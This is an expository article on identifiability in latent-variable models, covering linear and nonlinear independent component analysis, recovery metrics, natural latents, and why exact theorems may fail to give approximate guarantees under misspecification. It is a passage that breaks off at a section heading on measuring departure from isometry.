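# Exact and approximate identifiability: how the recovery of latent variables degrades when data are limited and assumptions are wrong

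## What identifiability theorems promise and what they assume

A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its unknown parts produce different distributions of data, so that unlimited data would determine those values. This property matters most for models with latent variables, which are unobserved variables used to explain the observed data. Psychologists explain test scores by latent abilities, and engineers explain a recording by the separate sounds that went into it. In both cases, different sets of latent variables might fit the data equally well. An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which all such sets are the same, apart from harmless differences such as the order in which the variables are listed.

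Most of these theorems are exact, meaning that if the conditions hold perfectly, so does the conclusion. Approximate identifiability results apply when the conditions only nearly hold. They bound the recovery error, and the bound shrinks to zero as the violation of the assumptions does. Such results are fairly recent. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, knew of no earlier robustness result for nonlinear models.

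### Latents, observations and the mixing function

In the usual set-up, a mixing function $f$ turns randomly drawn latent variables $S = (S_1, \dots, S_d)$ into observations $X = f(S)$. A common illustration, also used in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021), is a cocktail party where several people talk at once. The $S_i$ are their voices, the $X_i$ are the recordings from microphones around the room, and $f$ depends on the acoustics and the microphones' positions. A learner has only the recordings and must find a function that undoes $f$.

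In the strict textbook sense, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and $\mu = \sigma = 2$ give the same distribution of tosses, and no estimation method can distinguish them, however many tosses it uses.

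Strict uniqueness is too much to ask of latent variables. Nothing in the recordings determines which voice is number one, or whether a speaker was loud and far from the microphone or quiet and close to it. The useful notion is therefore identifiability up to a class of transformations. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, define it as follows. Fix a family of mixing functions, a family of latent distributions and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of allowed transformations. Take any two models from the family, $(f, S)$ and $(f', S')$, for which $f(S)$ and $f'(S')$ have the same distribution. The family is identifiable up to $\mathcal{H}$ if the map $f'^{-1} \circ f$, which carries the first model's latents to the second's, always belongs to $\mathcal{H}$. (It need only do so where the latents have positive probability,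 since data carry no information about the rest.)

Three classes cover most of the literature. Suppose the true latents are the temperature $T$ and the current $I$ in an electrical circuit, an example adapted from Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*:

- Permutation and rescaling: the learner may end up with $(-2I, 3T)$. Each recovered variable is a multiple of one true variable.
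- Elementwise transformation: the learner may end up with $(I^3, \tanh T)$. Each recovered variable is an invertible function of one true variable, but the scale may be bent.
- Affine transformation: the learner may end up with $(T + I, T - I)$. No information is lost, yet neither recovered variable means anything by itself.

A smaller class makes a stronger theorem. "The latents are identifiable" says little until one knows the class.

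### The model case: linear independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers statistically independent latents, or sources, from mixtures of them. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) described it as a search for the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the components. The central theorem concerns the linear model $X = AS$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. If the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine $S$ up to order and scale (the scale factor may be negative). Buchholz and colleagues credit this form of the theorem to Comon, but according to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois and Skitovich had in effect proved it in the 1950s.

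The argument begins with whitening, a linear transformation that makes the data's covariance matrix the identity. The scale of each source is arbitrary, so we can set every source's variance to 1. The mixing matrix for the whitened data must then be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. In two dimensions, that leaves a single unknown angle. Covariances alone cannot determine it, because whitened data have the same covariance matrix after any rotation.

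Assuming that the sources are independent can rule out most rotations of them. For example, two independent sources that are uniform on the same interval centred at zero have a joint distribution that is uniform over a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on a corner. The first coordinate can then reach its maximum only when the second is zero, so the two are no longer independent. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees preserve independence, and these just swap the sources or flip their signs.

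The general proof in two dimensions takes a few lines. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two sets of independent, unit-variance latents that explain the same white data, so that $S'$ is $S$ rotated by some angle $\theta$. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the densities of $S_1$ and $S_2$. The log-density of $S'$ at a point $(a, b)$ is

$$\log p_1(a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta) + \log p_2(-a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta).$$

The components of $S'$ are independent too, so this expression must equal a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, and its mixed second derivative in $a$ and $b$ must vanish:

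$$\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\bigl[(\log p_1)''(u) - (\log p_2)''(v)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for all } u, v.$$

This holds only if $\sin\theta\cos\theta = 0$, in which case the rotation is a harmless multiple of 90 degrees, or if both second derivatives are constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and only Gaussian densities have a log-density of that shape. One non-Gaussian source out of two is therefore enough to rule out all other rotations. The calculation needs smooth, positive densities, but Buchholz and colleagues remove that restriction by adding the same independent Gaussian noise to both sets of latents, which smooths their densities and leaves the argument intact.

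With two Gaussian sources the second way is open, and recovery fails completely. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The pair $(s_1\cos\theta - s_2\sin\theta,\; s_1\sin\theta + s_2\cos\theta)$ has exactly the same distribution for every $\theta$, and its components are again independent. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) uses this very map as its example of a spurious solution. Users of factor analysis, the older Gaussian relative of ICA, have long called the problem "factor rotation".

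### Why nonlinear mixing breaks the result

The natural next step would be to let $f$ be any smooth invertible function and keep the assumption of independent sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this fails badly. One of their constructions twists the plane. Take two independent standard Gaussian latents and rotate each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin:

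$$m(s) = R\bigl(\theta(\lVert s\rVert)\bigr)\,s,$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the rotation by $\theta$ and $\theta(\cdot)$ is any smooth function. With $\theta(r) = r$, points near the centre hardly move, points at distance 1 turn by about 57 degrees, and points further out turn more. A straight line through the origin becomes a spiral.

The map $m$ rotates each circle centered at the origin onto itself and preserves area, and the Gaussian density is constant on each circle, so $m(S)$ has the same distribution as $S$. Therefore $f$ and $f \circ m$ generate identically distributed data from identically distributed latents, but the latents of one are a swirled version of the latents of the other. Because $\theta(\cdot)$ was arbitrary, there are infinitely many such alternatives to $f$.

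Excluding Gaussian sources makes the linear model identifiable, but not the nonlinear one. Gresele and colleagues explain that because $f$ can be nonlinear, one can reshape each source into a Gaussian with an elementwise function, rotate the result, and then reshape it back. This mixes the sources but preserves their distribution. Buchholz and colleagues give a version for uniform sources on a cube that rotates points only inside a small ball, by an angle that falls to zero at the ball's edge. Knowing the correct $f$ everywhere near the boundary of the cube would therefore not rule out this mixing.

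Darmois had found a still more general obstacle by 1952. For any two observed variables with a joint density, the quantity $P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$, evaluated at the data, is uniformly distributed and independent of $X_1$. One can therefore construct independent components from any such data, even if the true sources were dependent, so assuming independence is not enough to identify the sources when $f$ is unrestricted.

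Identifiable versions of nonlinear ICA make an extra assumption about the sources or the mixing function. Some results use more information about the sources, such as their behaviour over time or an observed label that shifts their distributions. Others restrict the mixing function, for example to local isometries, which preserve distances between nearby points. Real data will satisfy either kind of assumption only roughly.

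### How researchers score recovery

Experiments need a number for how close an estimate $\hat S$ comes to the true $S$. The usual choice is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), whose use for this purpose *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. It pairs each true latent with one estimated latent, in whichever way gives the best total, and averages the absolute correlations:

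$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \bigl|\operatorname{corr}(S_i, \hat S_{\pi(i)})\bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing them up. A value of 1 means recovery up to order and scale. For two independent latents with equal variances, an estimate that is off by a rotation of 10 degrees scores 0.98. At 45 degrees, the worst case, it still scores 0.71. An MCC of 0.7 can therefore mean that the sources are as thoroughly mixed as a rotation can make them.

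Joshi and colleagues scored artificial estimates whose quality they knew in advance and found other cases where MCC is misleading. When the true latents correlate strongly with each other, nearly any mixture of them correlates strongly with each one, so MCC approaches 1 even for estimates that still mix them. Small samples also inflate MCC. With twice as many samples as estimated variables, pure noise scored 0.83, and they call MCC unreliable with fewer than about ten samples per estimated variable.

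The main alternative to MCC is $R^2$, the share of the true latents' variance that a regression on the estimate explains. Linear mixing does not affect it, so it suits theorems that guarantee recovery only up to an affine transformation. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC for its exact theorem about single latents and $R^2$ for its approximate theorem, which covers only groups of latents. For the approximate theorem, a high $R^2$ is not evidence that any single latent was recovered correctly.

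### Measuring information in bits

Correlation is of little use when latents are categorical or their relation to the data is far from linear. Measures from information theory work in both cases, and one example can illustrate them all. Someone tosses a fair coin $\Lambda$ out of sight, and two witnesses report the result as $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each witness is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other.

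| Quantity | In words | Formula | Value (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy $H(\Lambda)$ | Uncertainty about the coin | $-\sum P(\lambda)\log_2 P(\lambda)$ | 1 |
| Conditional entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ | Average uncertainty left after hearing one witness | $-\sum P(\lambda, x_1)\log_2 P(\lambda \mid x_1)$ | 0.47 |
| Mutual information $I(X_1; X_2)$ | How much one report reduces uncertainty about the other | $H(X_1) - H(X_1 \mid X_2)$ | 0.32 |
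| Conditional mutual information $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ | The same reduction for someone who already knows the coin | $H(X_1 \mid \Lambda) - H(X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda)$ | 0 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ of the same variables. It is the expected log-ratio of the two, taken under the first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

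The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are equal. Let $P$ be the true joint distribution of the two reports, which agree 82 per cent of the time, and let $Q$ be a model in which the reports are independent fair coin flips. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)$ is 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information in the table because mutual information is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.38 bits, so the divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

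### Natural latents

In a separate line of work, Wentworth and Lorell (*Natural Latents*, 2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about observables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ but may explain them with entirely different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Their motivating cases include translation between human and AI concepts, and the survival of scientific concepts when a new theory replaces an old one.

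The answer uses two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$.

*Mediation* requires that the observables are independent of each other given $\Lambda$:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \lambda) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \lambda).$$

For two observables this is the same as $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) = 0$. Whatever the observables have in common, $\Lambda$ accounts for it.

The deterministic form of *redundancy*, which Wentworth and Lorell use, requires that each observable alone determine $\Lambda$. That is, for every $i$ there is a function $f_i$ with $\Lambda = f_i(X_i)$, or equivalently $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = 0$. A weaker, stochastic form requires only that conditioning on any one observable give the same distribution over $\Lambda$ as conditioning on all of them, so that $P(\lambda \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(\lambda \mid x_i)$ for every $i$. The two forms differ if Alice's latent includes a private coin flip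 that affects nothing else. The flip can't be recovered from any observable, so the deterministic form fails by 1 bit, but the stochastic form can still hold exactly.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are the detailed states of well-separated chunks of the gas. Any one chunk is enough to determine the temperature (redundancy), and once the temperature is known, the molecular details of one chunk provide no further information about another (mediation). For a real gas, both conditions hold only approximately, but very closely. The hidden coin with two witnesses is much further from being a natural latent. It mediates perfectly between the reports, but misses deterministic redundancy by 0.47 bits and stochastic redundancy by 0.21 bits.

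Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is any mediator. In the exact case, redundancy means that Alice's latent equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are the same variable, and a variable that is independent of itself is constant, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a mediator that is a function of every mediator Bob could choose. Bob could choose $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself, so Alice's latent must be a function of each observable separately, which is redundancy. A natural latent need not exist, however. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be computed from each observable separately and the observables are independent given its value.

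Wentworth and Lorell's theorems compare one agent's latent with another's, whereas ICA theorems compare an estimate with the truth. The formal definition of identifiability also compares two models that fit equally well, but in ICA one of them can be the process that generated the data, provided that process lies in the assumed family. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require neither a true latent nor a family of mixing functions, but they guarantee less about the latent's form. They establish that one agent's latent is some function of the other's, but they don't fix its order, scale or coordinates.

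### Four idealisations

The first idealisation is that the model family is exactly right, for example that the sources are perfectly independent and the mixing function is exactly linear or exactly a local isometry. If the true process lies outside the family, which statisticians call misspecification, the theorem as stated no longer applies, even when the departure is too small to detect. Some theorems still hold in a weaker form under small departures, but others no longer guarantee anything.

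The second assumption is that the data distribution is known exactly. The definition of identifiability starts from two models whose data have the same distribution, and a finite sample can never establish that two distributions are the same. In linear ICA, for example, even slightly non-Gaussian sources are fully recoverable under the theorem. But the rotated models then predict almost the same data, and telling them apart could take an enormous sample.

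Third, training must reach the optimum. In *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Lyu and Fu (2022) point out that earlier proofs for nonlinear ICA assumed unlimited data, a learner able to represent any function, and an optimal solution of the training problem. The proofs equate the trained function with a difference of log-densities at every point of a continuous space, then differentiate the equation twice. That step is not valid when the equation holds only approximately and at scattered points.

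The idealised treatment of natural latents assumes that mediation and redundancy hold exactly and that the two agents' predictions agree exactly. Wentworth and Lorell relax the first assumption by allowing errors, measured in bits, in both conditions, but they still assume that the predictions are exactly equal.

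## Why some exact theorems say nothing about nearly correct models

An exact identifiability theorem establishes that zero mismatch implies zero error: if two models in the family generate identically distributed data, their latents agree up to the allowed transformations. Applications need a stronger statement, that small mismatch implies small error. Let $\delta$ be the mismatch, for instance the distance between the two data distributions. The stronger statement is that some function $\omega$ satisfies

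$$\text{recovery error} \le \omega(\delta), \qquad \omega(\delta) \to 0 \ \text{ as } \ \delta \to 0.$$

Exact identifiability does not imply approximate identifiability. Two polynomials that agree exactly on the interval from $-1/2$ to $1/2$ agree everywhere, so knowing a polynomial exactly on that interval determines its value at 2. But $x^{20}$ stays below one millionth on the interval and exceeds a million at $x = 2$. Someone who knows a polynomial on the interval only to within a millionth therefore knows nothing about its value at 2, unless they know a limit on its degree.

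Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, write that identifiability implies that one can estimate the true parameters to any desired precision, given enough data and computation. Even where that is true of each model separately, the amount of data and computation needed for a given precision may have no upper limit across the family.

### Compactness gives stability, but no rate

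An exact theorem does guarantee some stability when the set of models is compact and the data distribution varies continuously with the model. A set of models is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence converging to a model in the set, as is the case for neural networks of one fixed size with weights between $-10$ and $10$. Let $\theta$ be a model, consisting of a mixing function and a latent distribution, and let $P_\theta$ be the data distribution it generates. Count models that differ only by an allowed transformation as the same. If every model in the set is identifiable, the map from $\theta$ to $P_\theta$ is one-to-one. By a standard result in topology, a continuous one-to-one map on a compact set has a continuous inverse, so close data distributions must come from close models.

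The proof is by contradiction. If no suitable $\omega$ existed, there would be some $\varepsilon > 0$ and, for every $n$, a pair of models $\theta_n, \theta_n'$ at least $\varepsilon$ apart whose data distributions differ by less than $1/n$. By compactness, we can pick a subsequence along which $\theta_n$ converges to some $\theta$ and $\theta_n'$ to some $\theta'$. Continuity then gives $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$, so $\theta = \theta'$ by identifiability, which is impossible because the two limits are still at least $\varepsilon$ apart.

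This argument does not establish how fast $\omega$ falls, and it can fall too slowly to be useful. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + e^{-1/\theta^2}$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the coin is fair at $\theta = 0$. The parameter is identifiable and its range is compact, but the coins with $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 0.2$ differ in their chance of heads by about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$, so telling them apart would take on the order of $10^{21}$ tosses.

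To get a rate, one has to assume something quantitative. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* does this openly. Its approximate theorem allows blocks of the observations to remain dependent after conditioning on the latents $z$, and bounds the distance from the estimate $\hat z$ to the nearest admissible transformation of $z$:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\kappa\,\overline{\mathrm{Per}} + \hat\kappa\,\widehat{\mathrm{Per}}}{c}.$$

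The two $\mathrm{Per}$ terms bound the effect of the leftover dependence in the true and the estimated model, and $\kappa, \hat\kappa \ge 1$ measure how strongly each model amplifies it. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption that a latent error of size $r$ changes the conditional distribution of one block of observations by at least $cr$. So the linear rate is partly an input to the theorem. (For the coin above no positive $c$ exists, because the chance of heads is flat near $\theta = 0$.)

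### The density argument

Compactness fails for families of unlimited complexity, such as polynomials of every degree or networks of every size. Buchholz and Schölkopf argue that in such families an identifiability theorem can be true and still give no protection against small errors. A fuller version of the argument is in an appendix to Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*. It has three premises:

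1. Mixing functions in a family $\mathcal{F}$ are identifiable up to some class of harmless transformations.
2. Continuous injective functions in general are not. For the true $f \in \mathcal{F}$ there is a spurious $f'$ outside $\mathcal{F}$ that generates the same data from suitable latents, and those latents are not a harmless transformation of the true ones.
3. The family $\mathcal{F}$ is dense in the larger class. For every continuous injective function and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some member of $\mathcal{F}$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of it everywhere.

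By density, $\mathcal{F}$ contains a sequence $g_1, g_2, \dots$ that converges to the spurious $f'$. If $g_i$ and $f'$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon_i$, then applying them to the same latent draws $S'$ produces two data distributions whose Wasserstein distance is at most $\varepsilon_i$. (This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other.) Since $f'$ reproduces the true data exactly, $g_i$ reproduces them to within $\varepsilon_i$.

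However, the latents that $g_i$ assigns to the data approach those of $f'$, which are wrong by a fixed amount. As $i$ grows, the mismatch $\delta$ goes to zero but the recovery error does not, so no $\omega$ can exist. The exact theorem still holds, because each $g_i$ generates slightly different data from $f$.

For every sample size, $\mathcal{F}$ contains a badly wrong model that no statistical test could reliably distinguish from the truth. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues note that one can add a little noise to the observations and measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance for $n$ independent samples is at most $n$ times the distance for one, so it stays small if the single-sample distance is small enough.

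Density also makes the phrase "slightly misspecified" meaningless. If members of $\mathcal{F}$ come arbitrarily close to every continuous injective function, then every such function is at distance zero from $\mathcal{F}$. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that there is then no meaningful distance to the family. A theorem about functions "within $\delta$ of $\mathcal{F}$" would have to cover the spurious solutions as well.

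The difference between analytic and smooth functions shows how an exact theorem can stop applying when its assumptions are only nearly correct. An analytic function is one that a power series can represent near each point, and its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. A smooth function has derivatives of every order but need not have this property. For example, the function that equals 0 for $t \le 0$ and $e^{-1/t}$ for $t > 0$ is smooth, but its values at negative $t$ don't determine its values at positive $t$. Both classes approximate continuous functions on a bounded interval equally well, so data can hardly reveal which class contains the true function. Yet if that function were smooth but not analytic, a theorem that depends on analyticity would no longer guarantee its conclusion.

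### Polynomial and piecewise linear mixing

Buchholz and Schölkopf cite two published results as examples, one for polynomials and one for piecewise linear functions. The argument fits the second better than the first.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves the polynomial result. It assumes that the mixing function is a polynomial of degree $p$ and that the latents fill some region of space, but not that the latents are independent. A learner who reconstructs the data perfectly with a degree-$p$ polynomial then recovers the latents up to an affine transformation. The proof counts degrees. For example, with a single latent $z$, a learned latent $\hat z$ and $p = 2$, perfect reconstruction forces both $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ to be polynomials in $z$ of degree at most two. If $\hat z$ had degree two, $\hat z^2$ would have degree four, so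 $\hat z$ must be linear in $z$.

A small change to a function can change its degree or make it stop being a polynomial. The function $\sin z$ is not a polynomial of any degree, yet between $-1$ and $1$ it differs from $z - z^3/6 + z^5/120$ by less than 0.0002. If the degree is unlimited, polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on a closed, bounded region, meaning that they can approximate any such function as closely as desired (the Stone–Weierstrass theorem). Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues apply this theorem to independent latents that are uniform on a cube, where polynomials can approximate each spurious mixing function as closely as the true one.

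The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues requires the polynomial's matrix of coefficients to have full column rank, so there must be at least as many observed variables as possible terms. A polynomial of degree $p$ in $d$ latents has $\binom{p+d}{d}$ possible terms. With 10 latents and 10,000 observed pixels, this allows degree 6 (8,008 terms) but not degree 7 (19,448 terms). A version for sparse polynomials counts only the terms present, but their number still can't exceed the number of observed variables. So for data of a fixed dimension, the theorem does not cover a dense family. The density argument is a warning against inferring that a theorem about polynomials is nearly a theorem about everything because polynomials can approximate anything.

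Ahuja and colleagues do prove an approximate result for mixing functions that are only close to a degree-$p$ polynomial. They assume that the latents range over a cube from $-z_{\max}$ to $z_{\max}$ in each coordinate, with $z_{\max}$ large, and that several conditions on the encoder and decoder hold. In a polynomial approximation of the learned latents, the coefficients of the degree-$k$ terms then shrink roughly like $1/z_{\max}^{k-1}$. This bound improves as the latents' range grows, not as the mixing function gets closer to a polynomial, so it is not an $\omega(\delta)$ of the kind defined above. Small coefficients also don't guarantee that the nonlinear terms are small, because at the edge of the cube a degree-$k$ term with such a coefficient can reach $z_{\max}^k / z_{\max}^{k-1} = z_{\max}$, which is as large as a linear term with coefficient 1.

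Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, study latents whose distribution is a mixture of Gaussians. The mixing function is piecewise affine, as in a neural network with ReLU activations (units that output $\max(0, x)$). If it is also continuous and injective, the data determine both the latent distribution and the mixing function up to an affine transformation. This holds even if the number of Gaussians and the size of the network are unknown.

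Kivva and colleagues give all three premises of the density argument in their paper. They prove identifiability within the family, show that it fails once the mixing function can be arbitrary, and present the models' ability to approximate any distribution as a strength, because it means the assumptions do not reduce representational capacity. According to the density argument, this same capacity makes the theorem brittle. The researchers leave robustness and sample size to future work, and acknowledge that real models are typically misspecified.

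Their own tests don't settle the matter. In 50 simulations with a single-layer network and two or three Gaussians, the true parameters were always the unique best fit, even in some cases that violated the theorem's assumptions. But models this small have too few parameters to imitate a complicated spurious solution, and compactness gives reason to expect stability there.

### An autoencoder that moved away from the truth

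Buchholz and Schölkopf built a small example to test whether the weakness shows up in training. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which jointly trains an encoder network that maps observations to latents and a decoder network that maps latents back to observations. The latents were two independent standard Gaussians. The mixing function approximated a rotation whose angle varies with distance from the origin, which leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. The angle peaked at about 105 degrees, at a distance of 0.71. Points farther than 1 from the origin, about 61 per cent of the data, did not move.

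They proceeded in three steps:

- They trained the decoder on pairs of latents and swirled latents, and the encoder on the reverse task, until the mean squared error was below 0.001. Each network had three hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, so the decoder was a piecewise linear function $f$.
- They then took this $f$, not the original swirl, as the true mixing function and generated data $X = f(Z)$ from fresh Gaussian latents. The truth therefore lay in the piecewise linear family that the theorem of Kivva and colleagues covers.
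- Finally they trained a VAE on these data, starting from the correct decoder and encoder, with the encoder's noise set low.

The VAE moved away from the correct solution and ended at an orthogonal transformation of the data, so its latents were still swirled relative to the true ones. A rotation explains the data almost as well as $f$ does, because $f(Z)$ has nearly the same distribution as $Z$.

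Training began at the true solution, so the result can't be explained by a failure to find the right region. Buchholz and Schölkopf conclude that the learning signal was too weak to overcome the VAE's bias towards simple functions that preserve geometry. That seems right, but VAE training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, whereas the theorem concerns the likelihood itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the wrong answer has a higher likelihood, only that the right answer's advantage was too small to keep the networks there. It is also a single two-dimensional example, which they show as a picture without a score.

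If the true mixing function had been the identity, the same training on almost the same data would have produced the correct latents. The VAE's bias helps when the true mixing function is simple but hurts otherwise, and the data barely distinguish the two cases.

### Why an approximate theorem needs a selection rule

An exact theorem can apply to any two models that fit the data, but an approximate theorem usually cannot. Once the true mixing function may lie outside the identifiable family, many models can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and some of them have latents with no useful relation to the true ones. In nonlinear ICA, this happens even when the departure from the family is arbitrarily small. An approximate theorem must therefore specify a rule for choosing one model, and its guarantee applies only to that model. The rule can depend on the data distribution but not on the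 unknown $f$.

A natural rule is to pick the model that violates the assumptions least. Let $V(g) \ge 0$ measure how far a mixing function $g$ departs from the assumed family, and suppose that the true function has $V(f) = \delta$. Among all models that reproduce the data distribution exactly, choose one with the smallest $V$. The true model is itself a candidate, so the chosen $g$ satisfies

$$V(g) \le V(f) = \delta.$$

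Both functions are now close to the family, even though $f$ and $\delta$ are unknown. We still have to prove that if two models generate the same data and each has violation at most $\delta$, their latents are within $\omega(\delta)$ of each other. Buchholz and Schölkopf follow roughly this route for mixing functions that are nearly local isometries. They describe the minimisation as non-convex and difficult, so their rule is more a mathematical definition than a practical method.

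If the family is dense and $V$ is the distance to it, then $V$ is zero for every candidate, so the rule cannot distinguish between them and another criterion is needed. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues suggest penalising the degree of a polynomial, or a norm such as the size of its derivatives. A polynomial that approximates a spurious solution will generally need a higher degree or a larger norm than the true solution. Similarly, a piecewise linear function in the plane needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ triangles to approximate a smooth swirl to within $\varepsilon$, so close approximations are also complex.

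If the truth is only approximately polynomial, this works only when simple polynomials approximate the true function better than they approximate any spurious one. They say this condition is hard to formalise and to verify in practice. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) provides some experimental support for penalties in a related setting. It tested a penalty that favours mixing functions in which different sources move the observation in perpendicular directions. The penalty improved recovery even when the true function partly violated that principle, whereas maximum likelihood without the penalty found functions that systematically deviated from the principle.

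A further theorem from Ahuja and colleagues uses a hard limit on complexity instead of a penalty. The mixing function need not be a polynomial, but the learner has extra data from interventions that hold latent $z_i$ at a fixed value. One coordinate of the estimate, $\hat z_k$, is required to be constant within each such data set, so it cannot depend on the other latents on any slice of latent space where $z_i$ has one of the fixed values. Away from the slices it might, but if the second derivatives of the map from true to learned latents are at most $L$, the derivative of $\hat z_k$ with respect to each other latent is at most $L$ times the distance to the nearest slice. These derivatives stay below $\varepsilon$ if every point is within $\varepsilon/L$ of a slice. When the fixed values are drawn at random, the number of interventions needed grows roughly like $(L/\varepsilon)\log(L/\varepsilon)$.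 Without a finite $L$ the guarantee disappears, because $\hat z_k$ could be independent of the other latents on every slice and depend on them arbitrarily in between.

### What the exact theorems still contribute

Exact theorems are still useful, and Buchholz and Schölkopf call the polynomial and piecewise linear results important. Exact identifiability is a precondition for any approximate theorem that applies to all models fitting the data. If two models generate identical data from unrelated latents, the recovery error is large even at $\delta = 0$, and no choice of $\omega$ can reduce it. Exact theorems, together with the counterexamples that usually accompany them, therefore show which assumptions give any information about the latents.

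Kivva and colleagues give a compact counterexample of this kind. The mixing function is $|x|$, and the latent is an equal mixture of three Gaussians with the same variance, centred at $-2$, $-1$ and 3. Moving the middle centre from $-1$ to 1 leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, but no affine map turns one latent distribution into the other. Identifiability therefore requires some form of injectivity, however much data one has.

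The main theorem of Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues is informative in the same way. They allow very general nonlinear mixing but require the latents to be Gaussian with linear causal relations. Intervening once on each latent, in a way that cuts it off from its causes, then identifies the latents up to order and scale. With two fewer interventions than latents, recovery fails even up to a linear map. For example, with two latents and no interventions, the swirl is again a spurious solution. If the latents are uniform instead of Gaussian, intervening on every one of them may still not be enough. The information therefore comes from the interventions and the latent distribution together, and an approximate version of the theorem would have to control errors in both.

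An exact proof can also serve as the outline for a robust one. For local isometries, the exact proof first shows that the latents are determined up to a linear map, then applies linear ICA. Buchholz and Schölkopf follow the same two steps, with an error bound for each.

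## Mixing functions that nearly preserve distances

Buchholz and Schölkopf proved their robustness theorem for mixing functions that nearly preserve distances between nearby points. They showed that the latents can be recovered up to a rotation, a shift and a nonlinear error at most proportional to how far the mixing function is from preserving these distances exactly. The latents need not be independent, but if they are, linear ICA can then remove the rotation.

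### Exact local isometries

A mixing function $f$ is a local isometry if its Jacobian $Df$, the matrix of its partial derivatives, satisfies $Df^\top Df = I$ at every point. A tiny step in any direction in latent space then moves the observation by the length of that step. For example, rolling up a sheet of paper preserves distances measured along the paper, although it changes the straight-line distance between two corners.

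Suppose two local isometries $f$ and $g$ generate the same data. Then the map $g^{-1} \circ f$ between their latents is also a local isometry. Both latent spaces are $d$-dimensional, so the map has no extra dimension to bend into. By a 19th-century theorem of Liouville, it must be a rigid motion, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection, plus a shift.

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) turned this into a recovery method. The method starts with Hessian eigenmaps, an algorithm by Donoho and Grimes that fits a flat patch to each data point's nearest neighbours and then aligns the patches by solving an eigenvector problem. With unlimited data and a connected range of latents, this recovers the latents up to a linear map, and linear ICA then separates the individual latents. It is enough for the mixing function to be isometric after each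 latent is rescaled separately, possibly by a nonlinear function.

They tested the method on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images generated with StyleGAN2. Each set varied two factors, such as the colour and pose of a cat. On the cat images, the method reached an MCC of 0.97, while an autoencoder designed to find low-dimensional codes scored 0.39. The isometry was far from exact. For nearby pairs of images, the correlation between image distance and distance in the recovered coordinates was only 0.68, whereas a perfect isometry would give nearly 1. The exact theorem therefore doesn't explain why recovery worked so well.

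### Measuring the departure from isometry

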